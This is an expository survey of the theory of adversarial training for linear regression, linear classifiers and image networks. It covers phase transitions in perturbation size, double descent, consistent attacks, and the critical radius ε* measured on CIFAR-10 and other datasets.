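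For two independent features with equal true weights and variances of 1 and 0.01, the upper threshold stays near 1.25, but the lower one drops from 0.80 to 0.11 because a small perturbation can overwhelm a feature whose typical size is 0.1. Between the thresholds, the solution has the form of ridge regression with some penalty λ, which multiplies the weight on a feature of variance v by v/(v + λ). At λ = 0.1, the high-variance feature keeps 91% of its weight and the low-variance feature keeps 9%. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 attack therefore shrinks the weights on weak features gradually, whereas Tsipras and colleagues describe features being dropped one by one under ℓ∞ attacks.

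### Samples and parameters growing together

With unlimited data, there is no gap between training and test performance, so a theory of generalization needs a different limit. In the proportional regime, the number of samples n and the number of parameters p both grow to infinity while their ratio n/p stays fixed. The estimation error does not vanish because the amount of data per parameter stays finite. But random differences between datasets average out, so the trained model's risk converges to a single number that theorists can compute.

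Javanmard and colleagues derived exact error curves for the regression problem above. The standard and robust risks depend on the trained weights only through their length and their distance from θ₀, so the theory only has to predict these two numbers. They rewrote training as a min-max problem that is linear in the n-by-p matrix of random inputs. The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem then let them replace the matrix with two random vectors, and the problem reduced to a min-max over five scalars. Simulations with 1,000 parameters closely matched the predicted curves.

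Their plots use as much noise as signal, which corresponds to σ = 1 in the worked example. When there are fewer samples than parameters, standard risk falls as ε rises from zero to moderate values, and it falls fastest when n/p is close to 1. The benefit shrinks as data become more plentiful, and with ten samples per parameter the curve is almost flat at ε = 0 and then climbs. Clean training on scarce data fits the noise and gets the weights badly wrong, so a penalty on large weights helps more than it hurts. With plentiful data, the weights are already nearly right, and shrinking them mostly adds bias. The noisy example with unlimited data is the limit of this trend, where standard risk is flat at ε = 0 and only rises.

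The same calculation shows double descent under adversarial training. At small ε, standard risk rises to a peak near p = n and then falls as p/n increases further. As ε grows, the peak moves to larger p/n. This matches the analogy Yu and colleagues drew from their image networks, where increasing ε had much the same effect as reducing width.

Ribeiro and colleagues explain when a linear model with more parameters than samples still fits its data exactly. Many weight vectors then satisfy Xθ = y, and the shortest of them is called the minimum-norm interpolator. They prove that it minimizes the adversarial loss if and only if

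$$\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},$$

where α̂ is the vector that maximizes αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. (For attacks in other norms, the interpolator is the shortest in the matching dual norm.) One training point shows why the change is abrupt. Let x have length 1, let y = 1 and set θ = ax. For a between 0 and 1, the worst-case residual is 1 − a + εa, a straight line in a. It slopes down when ε < 1, which makes a = 1 optimal, and up when ε > 1, which makes a = 0 optimal. At ε = 1 the solution jumps from a perfect fit to nothing.

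With more points, the collapse can happen in stages. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels 1 and 2, the formulas give an exact fit up to ε ≈ 0.56 and zero weights from ε = 0.75. Just above 0.56, the model still fits the point labelled 1 exactly but starts to miss the point labelled 2. Ridge regression has no such threshold for an exact fit, since its training error reaches zero only as the penalty approaches zero. In simulations with 60 samples and 200 features, the training error of adversarially trained models dropped abruptly at the predicted ε̄.

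In the simulated Gaussian data, ε̄ rises with the number of features per sample. This helps explain why the double-descent peak moves, because at a larger ε a model needs more parameters before adversarial training makes it fit the data exactly. However, this exact fit is to the unperturbed training points. The robust training loss in regression is never zero for a model with non-zero weights, because the attack adds ε‖θ‖ to every residual. So ε̄ is related to the robust interpolation threshold but is not the same quantity.

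### When more parameters hurt

In plain linear regression, adding a parameter means adding an input feature, which changes the data as well as the model. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, use a random-features model to vary model size without changing the data. This is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N second-layer weights. The data still follow a noisy linear rule with ‖θ₀‖ = 1, and N, n and the input dimension d grow in proportion.

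Without attacks, this model performs best as N/n goes to infinity. Under attack, with three samples per input dimension and no label noise, robust risk is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 for ε up to 0.5, and rises as more parameters are added beyond that point. With label noise of variance 0.5, the same holds for ε up to 0.05. When data are more plentiful, even a weak attack with ε = 0.1 can make robust risk lowest at N < n. The peak also moves to higher N/n as ε grows, as it does in linear regression.

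For ε ≥ 1, the adversarially trained model has a higher robust risk than a model that always predicts zero, regardless of the number of parameters. Training could have chosen zero weights, so the trained model's robust loss on the training set can't be higher than the zero model's. Its worse performance on test data must therefore come from a robust generalization gap. In the worked example with unlimited data, where there is no gap, adversarial training at ε = 1 still beats the zero model by 10%.

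This is a kind of overfitting, but it depends on N, n and ε, not on training time. It also doesn't mean that extra parameters are harmful in general. In one simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, adding features made the minimum-norm interpolator more robust when the norm it minimized matched the attack. They also cite examples of the opposite effect when the norms don't match.

### Classification and the shape of the data

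Classifiers use only the sign of θᵀx, which changes the results considerably. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) computes exact standard and robust errors in the proportional regime, with separate perturbation radii for training and evaluation. In its main examples, each class is Gaussian and the attack is bounded in ℓ∞. Both errors fall steadily as the number of samples per dimension grows, with no double-descent peak.

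Their calculation includes an exact counterpart of the robust interpolation threshold. For a given training radius, this is the largest number of samples per dimension at which some linear classifier can still classify every perturbed training point correctly. A larger radius lowers the threshold. In this setting, both test errors drop sharply just past the threshold instead of peaking there, even though no linear classifier can fit the perturbed training set anymore.

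With enough data, the training radius can stop affecting the error. For ℓ2 attacks with class centres at distance 1 from the origin, Taheri and colleagues prove that training at any ε from 0 to 1 reaches the best possible robust error as the number of samples per dimension goes to infinity. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) prove for a different data model that if all features are of a single type, the standard and robust errors of adversarially and cleanly trained classifiers differ by at most a constant divided by n/d. The regression example suggests a reason. With identical features and plenty of data, adversarial training mainly rescales θ₀, and multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change any classification.

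Adversarial training has a lasting effect only if features differ, because only then can it change the direction of the weights. Tanner and colleagues study this with blocks of features that vary in how well they predict the label and how easily an attacker can disturb them. They split robust error into the standard error and a boundary error, the share of points that are classified correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Turning the weights towards the true direction lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error. Putting more of the protection on fragile features lowers the boundary error but raises the standard error, and they prove that this reduces robust error when the attack is weak enough.

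Even among linear classifiers, the shape of the curve of robust error against training radius thus depends on which directions the attack uses. If the attack mostly uses directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training ε removes the boundary error, and robust error falls to the level of standard error. If the attack uses the directions that determine the label, robust error is lowest at one intermediate training ε and rises beyond it.

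### Perturbations that change the right answer

All of these risks are computed with the original label, even after the attacker moves the input. When ε is large, the moved input may deserve a different label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, define a consistent attack as one that flips the model's prediction without changing the true score, which is the quantity that determines the label, or the label's probability if labels are noisy. Their consistent robust error counts only mistakes that the attacker can cause without changing that score.

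If the true score is w*ᵀx, a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w*. Let w be the model's weights and w⊥ the part of w perpendicular to w*. A consistent ℓ2 attack on x exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\|_2\ge|w^\top x| ,$$

while an unrestricted attack needs only ε‖w‖₂ ≥ |wᵀx|. Take again the classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8) and the point (0.5, 0), which has margin 0.3, and suppose the true label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. An unrestricted attack succeeds at ε = 0.3 and a consistent one at 0.375. From ε = 0.5, the attacker can push the point across the true boundary, and even a perfect classifier counts as wrong on it.

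The definition excludes some attacks that preserve the true label. For example, the unrestricted attack at ε = 0.3 moves the point to (0.32, −0.24), where the true label is still positive, but the attack isn't consistent because it changes the score from 0.5 to 0.32. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that the consistent error is therefore a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

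The gap between the bounds depends on how well the model has learned. With Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the consistent error at ε equals the ordinary robust error at ρε, where ρ is ‖w⊥‖/‖w‖ for an ℓ2 attack. If the learned weights are 30 degrees away from the true ones, ρ = 0.5, so a consistent attack of size ε causes the same error as an ordinary attack of half that size. For a perfect classifier, ρ = 0 and consistent attacks have no effect.

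The same idea applies to the regression example. The trained model cθ₀ is always parallel to the true weights, so a perturbation that leaves the right answer unchanged also leaves the model's prediction unchanged. Up to ε = 0.80 the model is perfect, and its entire robust risk, as much as 0.64, comes from perturbations that change the right answer. Past 0.80, adversarial training sacrifices accuracy to defend against those perturbations alone. Both thresholds in the example arise because perturbed inputs keep their old labels.

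Robust error is still useful in general, because in high dimensions even a modest misalignment leaves many inputs open to consistent attacks. For Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 in 3,072 dimensions and learned weights 30 degrees from the true ones, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues gives a probability of about 99% that an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 can flip a prediction without changing the true score. Research on images assumes that small perturbations do not change the true class, which is reasonable at 8/255. But at thresholds like 0.80 and 1.25, the attacker can move the true answer by about one standard deviation, so these thresholds are poor guides to what happens at 8/255.

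### Exact training dynamics

The curves so far describe the solution that training would reach if it ran to completion. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives differential equations that predict the robust risk throughout training when the dimension is large. The equations apply to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each sample.

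For the squared loss, the average update has the form of a ridge regression update whose learning rate and penalty both change as training goes on. They depend on one ratio q, the length of the weights divided by the root-mean-square residual. The learning rate is multiplied by 1 + kεq, and the effective ridge penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+k\varepsilon/q}{1+k\varepsilon q} .$$

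At ε = 1, the penalty is about 8.3 when q = 0.1, exactly 1 when q = 1, and about 0.12 when q = 10. Adversarial training therefore penalizes weights less as the model's errors shrink relative to the size of its weights. In the worked example at ε = 1, the optimum has c = 1/2 and a root-mean-square residual of 1/2, so q = 1 and the penalty is 1. Ridge regression with that penalty also halves the weights.

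The two thresholds reappear as the learning rate approaches zero. The effective penalty tends to zero for ε up to 0.80, settles at a finite value between 0.80 and 1.25, and grows without bound above 1.25. This analysis assumes that q converges, which Sabelli supports with simulations. At a fixed positive learning rate and in finite dimension, neither the residuals nor the weights vanish, so neither threshold is sharp in ordinary training.

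No constant learning rate guarantees that adversarial training keeps moving the weights closer to the robust optimum. Clean least squares without noise has this guarantee below a certain learning rate, because every residual is zero at its optimum and the updates stop. Under attack, individual samples still produce non-zero updates at the robust optimum, which keep pushing the weights away from it.

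That movement could raise robust risk late in training, but it would not be robust overfitting. Each step in Sabelli's model uses a fresh sample, so the model can't memorize a fixed set of examples through repeated passes. The expected loss on the next training sample always equals the current robust test risk, so one can't fall while the other rises.

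## The perturbation size at which adversarial training departs from clean training

With noisy labels, adversarial training changes the solution of a linear regression at every ε above zero, but a small enough change makes no practical difference. Clean training on a finite sample already misses the true weights by some random amount, and nobody could detect a much smaller shift. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing and colleagues ask how large ε must be before the shift exceeds this random error.

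Xing and colleagues wanted to explain a mismatch between theory and practice. Several convergence proofs for adversarially trained networks assume a very small ε, at which adversarial training amounts to clean training with a little extra error. In practice, people train CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, where the best robust accuracy at the time was about 67%, compared with more than 90% standard accuracy for clean training. Xing and colleagues suspected that the proofs and the experiments used values of ε on opposite sides of a transition, and they called the boundary ε*.

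### The critical order in linear regression

Their Theorem 1 covers regression with n samples, d independent standard Gaussian features, label noise of constant variance and an ℓ2 attack. The length of the true weight vector θ₀ neither grows nor vanishes as n increases. Let θ⁽ᵗ⁾(ε) be the weights after t steps of gradient descent from zero on the adversarial loss, and let s be the typical size of the random error in the cleanly trained weights (the square root of their summed variances). If ε is of smaller order than √(d/n), then with a suitable learning rate and stopping time T,

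$$\frac{\|\theta^{(t)}(\varepsilon)-\theta^{(t)}(0)\|}{s}\to 0\quad\text{for all } t\le T .$$

So the two training paths stay together at every step, not only at the end.

If ε is of larger order than √(d/n), the outcome depends on d/n. When d/n tends to zero, the same ratio for the final weights grows without bound, so the two solutions are statistically different. When d/n stays bounded away from zero, the adversarially trained weights shrink to zero and the model predicts zero for every input.

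The first of these outcomes follows from a short calculation. With many samples per feature, the random error in the clean weights is about σ√(d/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The shrinkage in the earlier example with noisy labels was about kεσ, with k ≈ 0.80. Dividing it by the random error gives

$$\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{random error}}\approx\frac{0.80\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d/n}} ,$$

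and the noise level cancels. Take d = 100, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, so that the weights shrink by 0.08. With ten thousand samples the random error is 0.1 and hides the shift. With a million samples it is 0.01, and the shift is eight times larger. Neither ε nor the amount of shrinkage has changed.

The collapse to zero follows from a result by Ribeiro and colleagues, who proved the exact threshold on ε above which all the weights are zero. For the Gaussian data of Theorem 1 with σ = 1 and d/n = 2, that threshold is about 2.0, or 1.4 times √(d/n). As long as d/n does not vanish, the threshold stays within a constant multiple of √(d/n), so any ε of larger order than √(d/n) exceeds it.

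Javanmard and colleagues found smooth error curves in the proportional regime with a fixed ε. The theorem does not cover this regime because ε and √(d/n) are then of the same order.

### Why the transition has no exact location

This phase transition in ε is only a matter of asymptotic order. The ratio above rises in proportion to ε and passes through 1 without a kink, so no single value of ε marks the change. The theorem also requires a wide margin, since a footnote defines "much smaller than √(d/n)" to mean smaller by more than any power of log n.

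In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo (2024) derive the limiting distribution of adversarially trained weights for linear, logistic and other regression models. They fix the number of features and set ε = η/n^γ for constants η and γ. If γ > 1/2, the limiting distribution is the same as for clean training. If γ < 1/2, the shift caused by the attack dominates the random error, and the weights approach their true values at the slower rate n^γ. At the boundary, γ = 1/2, an ℓ2 attack moves the clean limiting distribution by a fixed amount proportional to η, so there is no threshold in η. For the regression above, the weights shift by a distance of kση/√n, which is again kσε.

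Under an ℓ∞ attack, adversarial training has a positive probability of setting the weight of an irrelevant feature, whose true weight is zero, to exactly zero. This happens only at the critical order, γ = 1/2.

A model can still learn the right weights in this setting when ε exceeds the critical order, because ε shrinks as n grows. In a simulation with ten features, an ℓ∞ attack and η = 1, Xie and Huo increased the sample size from 100 to 1,000. The error in the weights fell from 0.57 to 0.24 for γ = 1/3, from 0.24 to 0.05 for γ = 1/2, and from 0.09 to 0.03 for γ = 1.

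Exact thresholds exist for a given dataset with more features than samples, where clean training from zero finds the minimum-norm interpolator. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, a 2022 paper, reported that adding features at a fixed ε can change the solution abruptly. Ribeiro and colleagues' formulas give the values of ε at which the change starts and ends. For 100 samples with 10,000 standard Gaussian features, √(d/n) is 10. In a typical draw, adversarial training returns the clean solution up to an ε of roughly 3.7 and sets all weights to zero from about 12.6. Both thresholds are of order √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor in the lower one, but the change spans more than a threefold range of ε.

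Xing and colleagues also found a change near √(d/n) in simulations. They repeated clean training 300 times with n = 100 and d = 2, 5 or 10 to measure how much the final weights vary by chance, then tested whether adversarially trained weights could have come from the same distribution. The p-value began to drop steeply when ε was close to √(d/n). In a separate simulation, the relative distance between clean and adversarially trained weights, tracked over 100 training steps, grew with ε.

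### Replacing the path with a loss

Nobody can easily repeat this comparison for a deep network, which has millions of weights and no formula for their random error. Xing and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needs only the final losses. Write R̂ for a loss on the training set and R for the expected loss on new data. The generalization gap of clean training is

$$\Delta = R(\hat\theta(0),0)-\hat R(\hat\theta(0),0),$$

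where θ̂(ε) is the model trained at ε and the second argument is the perturbation size used to compute the loss. Theorem 2 compares this gap with the amount by which adversarial training raises the training loss. Below the order √(d/n) the rise is negligible relative to Δ, and above it the rise is not. This suggests a definition that works for any model:

$$\varepsilon^*=\sup\{\varepsilon:\ \hat R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon),\varepsilon)\le R(\hat\theta(0),0)\}.$$

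ε* is the largest perturbation size at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than the test loss of a cleanly trained model.

The argument for the substitute relies on the clean and adversarial losses both being convex in linear regression, so neither has separate local minima where gradient descent could end up. If the two losses are nearly the same, their gradients are too, and the gradient descent paths stay close.

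Theorem 2 is supposed to hold however d and n grow, and that appears to be too strong. For small ε the attack raises the training loss by about 2kεσ, in direct proportion to ε. The expected gap is about 2σ²d/n when there are many samples per feature. Setting the two equal gives

$$\varepsilon^*\approx 1.25\,\sigma\,\frac{d}{n},$$

which is of order d/n and not √(d/n). With a thousand features, a million samples and σ = 1, √(d/n) is about 0.032. Training at ε = 0.01 shifts the weights by only a quarter of their random error, but it raises the loss by 0.016, eight times the expected gap of 0.002. The loss definition puts ε* at 0.00125, about 25 times lower than √(d/n).

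The two criteria agree in order of magnitude when d is comparable to n. They also agree when d is fixed, because chance variation in the training loss, of order 1/√n, outweighs the expected gap. The simulations used at most ten features, so they could not have revealed the difference between the criteria. With plentiful data, the loss can show a departure from clean training at a much smaller perturbation size than the one at which the weights move noticeably.

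Comparing losses misses more in a deep network, where the loss isn't convex and two training runs can end with equal losses but very different weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) plotted the adversarial loss along a one-dimensional slice of weight space. Starting from random weights, the curve looked convex for small ε but not as ε grew. The argument for comparing losses is therefore most plausible at small ε and weaker in the range where one would want to detect a departure from clean training.

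Xing and colleagues extend both theorems to a two-layer network, but only in a case close to linear regression. The network has infinitely many hidden units, a smooth activation function φ, a fixed second layer and first-layer weights that start near zero. If those weights stay small, φ(xᵀθⱼ) is approximately φ(0) + φ′(0)xᵀθⱼ, and the network is approximately a linear function of x. The individual weights of two such networks can't be compared directly, but their predictions are similar when ε is small. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) had already studied linear regression and two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*. Neither setting resembles an image network that learns its own features.

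### Computing ε* on CIFAR-10

To find ε* for a network, Xing and colleagues train it on clean images and record the test loss. They then train it adversarially at several radii and interpolate to find the radius at which the adversarial training loss equals that test loss. They measured the following for an 18-layer residual network (PreActResNet18) on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, computing both losses at the training radius.

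| ε | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0761 | 0.1837 | 6.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.1802 | 0.2937 | 10.2% |
| 1/255 | 0.2148 | 0.3710 | 12.8% |
| 2/255 | 0.3411 | 0.5218 | 19.0% |

The benchmark is 0.1837, the test loss at ε = 0. The adversarial training loss is just below it at 0.5/255 and above it at 1/255, so linear interpolation gives

$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.1837-0.1802}{0.2148-0.1802}\approx0.55 .$$

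The paper reports that adversarial training departs from clean training at a perturbation size of ε* = 0.5/255. Training loss, test loss and test error all rise from the first row of the table, with no jump at ε*, which is the point where one of these curves crosses a chosen level.

The crossing is also sensitive to the clean test loss. If that loss had been 0.20, ε* would have been 0.79/255. Each row comes from the epoch with the lowest adversarial test loss, which was between epochs 101 and 104 of 200. Adversarial training loss usually keeps falling after that, so measuring it at the end of the run would probably give a larger ε*.

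This method is slow. On the paper's hardware, clean training on CIFAR-10 took 20 minutes and adversarial training at a single ε took 10 hours. Xing and colleagues use a shortcut that saves about 80% of the running time. They fine-tune the clean network on attacked images at a few similar values of ε, then extrapolate to the benchmark loss. For ℓ∞ attacks with all 50,000 training images, the estimates ranged from 0.52/255 to 0.59/255, close to the full calculation. The estimates were less accurate with 10,000 images, where they ranged from 1.7/255 to 4.7/255 for a true value of 3.3/255, and for ℓ2 attacks, where they were 19% to 30% too low.

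### Measured values and common training radii

Xing and colleagues computed ε* under ℓ∞ attacks for several combinations of dataset and architecture. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The width in the table is the number of hidden units in the first fully connected layer.

| Dataset | Network | Training images | ε* |
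|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet34, width factor 1 | 50,000 | 1.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet34, width factor 10 | 50,000 | 1.1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 |
| SVHN | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 4.9/255 |
| MNIST | Small network, width 128 | 50,000 | 48.0/255 |
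| MNIST | Small network, width 16 | 50,000 | 26.1/255 |

Changing the training objective made little difference to ε*. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, ε* was 0.7/255 for TRADES and 0.8/255 for MART, which gives misclassified images more weight.

The usual training radii are above ε* in every case: 8/255 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and 0.3, or 76.5/255, for MNIST. The usual radius is about 16 times ε* for PreActResNet18 trained on all of CIFAR-10, but only 1.6 times ε* for SVHN and the wider MNIST network. Since the theory defines the transition only up to a constant factor, the CIFAR-10 result is decent evidence that standard practice is far from clean training, while the SVHN and MNIST results are compatible with the usual radius being right at the transition. Under ℓ2 attacks, ε* for CIFAR-10 was 24.8/255, or about 0.10, a fifth of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

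Xing and colleagues take the MNIST rows as support for using wider networks, whose extra capacity lets them fit stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, widening WideResNet34 tenfold left ε* unchanged. They suggest that even the wide version may be too small, but the narrow version has twice the ε* of PreActResNet18 with far fewer parameters.

A likely reason is that the benchmark also changes. A network that does worse on clean test images has a higher clean test loss, which an adversarially trained network can match at a larger ε. This may also be why ε* is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 is harder.

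### Why more data lowers ε*

For a fixed architecture, sample size has the largest effect on ε* in the table. Using five times as many CIFAR-10 images cut ε* from 3.3/255 to 0.5/255, and doubling the CIFAR-100 sample cut it from 4.0/255 to 1.0/255. These are reductions by factors of about 6.6 and 4. If ε* scaled as √(d/n), the factors would be 2.2 and 1.4, and if it scaled as d/n, they would be 5 and 2. The measured decline is therefore closer to d/n, the order the loss calculation gives, although two comparisons can't establish a rate and d has no obvious equivalent for these networks.

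Xing and colleagues offer two explanations. With more data, clean training generalizes better, so its test loss falls towards its training loss, which reduces how much an attack can raise the loss. They also cite evidence that networks trained on more data have larger weights, which suggests that fitting the attacked images takes more capacity than the architecture has.

The first explanation limits what we can infer about robustness from ε*. In the regression example, increasing the sample size from ten thousand to a million took the fixed ε = 0.1 from the critical order to ten times above it. Adversarial training's target is the weight vector with the lowest robust risk, which is about 8% shorter than θ₀, and its random error around that target fell roughly tenfold with the larger sample. It looks less like clean training only because both methods reach their different targets more accurately.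 Xing and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that a larger sample can separate the two methods without harming adversarial training.

They also caution that ε* is a diagnosis, not a rule for choosing a radius. Yet they describe an ε far above ε* as too strong for the data and the training set-up, and suggest two remedies. One is a larger network, which would raise ε*. The other is more data or more information from the existing data, which by their own measurements would lower ε*. More data could still make the model more robust, even if ε* falls. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) simulated linear regression at ε = 0.3 and found that a two-stage method using extra data beat ordinary adversarial training as the number of features per labelled sample grew.

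### Whether the paths of deep networks really separate

Because ε* depends only on final losses, Xing and colleagues looked for separate evidence that networks trained above it reach a different region of weight space. Along with experiments on overfitting, they tested mode connectivity, which means that a path through weight space joins two trained networks without passing through weights that perform badly. When such a path exists, people often say that both networks are in the same basin of the loss.

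They took a clean and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, both at epoch 101, and trained a third set of weights to serve as the bend in a curve between them. They then mapped the clean training loss across the plane through these three points. With an adversarial radius ε of 0 or 0.5/255, the low-loss region was almost symmetric between the two networks and contained most of the curve. At 2/255 and 8/255, it shifted towards the clean network. They conclude that adversarial training gradually moves out of the clean basin as ε increases.

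An earlier experiment casts doubt on that reading. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained similar curves between clean and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They found no barrier in the standard loss. The loss was higher towards the adversarially trained end, but they call this an artifact of that network's higher standard error. Standard loss will be lower near the clean network whenever the other network does worse on clean images, whether or not a barrier separates them.

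Zhao and colleagues found a barrier in robust loss at a perturbation size of 8/255. Networks partway along the curve were more vulnerable to attack than the adversarially trained network at its end. But they also found such barriers between two independently trained robust networks, so a barrier doesn't show that one network has departed from clean training. When they trained the curve on attacked images, they could connect two robust networks by a robust path.

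Later papers don't seem to have used or disputed ε* by name. Xing restates the transition in a doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Theory for Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, and argues for adapting the training configuration and network structure to it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion by a different method. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, they prove that small perturbations keep a simplified transformer's training path close to the one it follows in clean training.

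In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) study the tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one image changes the predictions on others. They derive a difference between the clean and adversarial kernels that grows with ε, and suggest that this is why adversarial training harms standard accuracy. Their proof treats the perturbation as random and independent of the image and the network, so it covers noise rather than an attack. The proof gives no threshold in ε, and their experiments use only ε = 8/255.

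The most direct recent evidence about the training paths concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the training loss around the current weights. In clean training with step size η, sharpness first rises and then oscillates around 2/η. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that sharpness evolves very differently in adversarial training, across several architectures, datasets and attack methods. In logistic regression with large steps, the clean training loss is erratic until a transition, after which it falls steadily, and the early instability speeds up convergence. The paper finds that adversarial training can lack both the transition and the speed-up.

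## How the amount of training data changes the effect of perturbation size

The critical attack strength ε* falls as the training set grows, so with more data, adversarial training starts to differ from clean training at a smaller perturbation size. This difference could make a model better or worse, so several papers have fixed ε, varied the number of training samples n, and measured the error. Their results can look contradictory, partly because they measure different errors and partly because the effect of more data reverses when ε is large compared with the difference between the classes.

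### Weak and strong adversaries

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies data with a random label y = ±1 and independent Gaussian features, each with mean yμ and standard deviation σ, under an ℓ∞ attack. Its "cross generalization gap" is the test loss of the adversarially trained model minus that of the cleanly trained one, both on unperturbed inputs. The loss is −y(w·x), with each weight limited to the range from −1 to 1, so the gap is a difference in loss rather than in error rate.

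For a model with a single feature x and label y, let u be the average of yx over the training set. Clean training maximizes uw over weights w between −1 and 1, so w is 1 if u is positive and −1 if u is negative. Adversarial training maximizes uw − ε|w|, which gives the same weight when |u| is above ε and zero when |u| is below ε.

The published solution is slightly different. It reverses the weight when |u| is below ε, which can't be optimal. With u = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, a weight of zero scores 0 and a weight of −1 scores −0.8. Correcting this halves the gap but leaves its thresholds where Chen and colleagues put them. The corrected gap is

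$$g_n=\mu\,\big[\Pr(0<u<\varepsilon)-\Pr(-\varepsilon<u<0)\big],\qquad u\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\ \sigma^2/n\right).$$

The first probability is the chance that adversarial training discards a weight with the right sign, and the second is the chance that it discards one with the wrong sign. For μ = 1 and σ = 2, the formula gives these gaps:

| ε | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
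| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With very few samples, the sign of u is often wrong, so discarding the weight does little harm on average. More samples make the sign reliable, and the gap grows. If ε is below μ, u eventually settles above ε, so adversarial training keeps the weight and the gap closes. If ε is above μ, u settles below ε, and adversarial training always discards the weight.

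The threshold between the weak and strong regimes is therefore ε = μ, half the distance between the class centres. With several features, ε must be below every non-zero mean for the weak regime and above all of them for the strong regime. This phase transition in ε appears only in how the gap changes with sample size.

Near the threshold, a weak adversary is hard to distinguish from a strong one. At ε = 0.9, the gap peaks at about 24 samples and falls below 0.03 at about 1,400. At ε = 0.99, it peaks at about 42 samples and doesn't fall below 0.03 until about 140,000.

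Chen and colleagues found the same two regimes for features that take only two values, yθ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθ otherwise. The gap oscillates in this model, so their proof concerns the curve it oscillates around. The threshold is ε = θτ, again the mean of the feature. With θ = 1 and τ = 0.1, an attack of size 0.2 is in the strong regime, even though it can't change the sign of the feature in any example. The regime depends on how informative the feature is on average, as does Tsipras and colleagues' rule for when a feature is worth using.

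### When the model itself gets worse

The gap can grow even when the adversarially trained model isn't getting worse. Chen and colleagues also simulated linear regression with one Gaussian feature, where the gap in squared test loss grew with n even at ε = 0.05. The gap started at minus infinity because, with a single sample, the clean estimate divides by an input that may be close to zero. This makes its expected squared error infinite, while the adversarial estimate's stays finite. More data improved the clean estimate, which removed the adversarial estimate's advantage.

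Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, measured the adversarially trained model's standard test loss alone. In the same kind of regression, more data lowered that loss when ε was below a threshold somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and raised it when ε was above the threshold. So at ε = 0.05, more data widens the gap even though it lowers the model's test loss.

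For the Gaussian classification model, Min and colleagues describe three regimes. Under a weak adversary, more data always lowers the standard loss. Under a medium adversary, with ε just below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added, which they call double descent. Under a strong adversary, with ε at or above μ, the loss may dip at first but then rises with more data.

The proof uses the same solution with reversed weights, and correcting it matters more here. If the reversed weight is replaced with zero, the expected loss falls steadily with n for every ε below μ, and the medium regime disappears, but the strong regime remains. At ε = 1.5 in the example above, the standard loss rises from −0.30 with four samples to −0.16 with 16 and −0.01 with 100, as the weight goes to zero.

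Their experiments with misclassification error give better evidence for a medium regime. They drew a single feature with μ = σ = 1 and chose the cut-off that made the fewest errors on the perturbed training set. For ε up to 0.5, the standard error fell as the training set grew beyond three samples. For ε between 0.7 and 1.0 it rose and then fell, and for larger ε it kept rising. For support vector machines in two dimensions, the effect of more data switched from lowering the test loss to raising it between ε = 0.5 and 0.7, although μ was 1 in each coordinate. The boundary at exactly ε = μ is therefore specific to the simplest model.

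The strong regime in the cut-off experiment occurs because the attack moves the average example of each class to the other side of zero. At ε = 1.5, the average positive example shifts from 1 to −0.5 and the average negative one from −1 to 0.5. A cut-off at zero then misclassifies 69% of the perturbed points, while one far out to either side misclassifies only half of them. With more data, training more reliably produces a far cut-off, which also misclassifies about half of the clean inputs.

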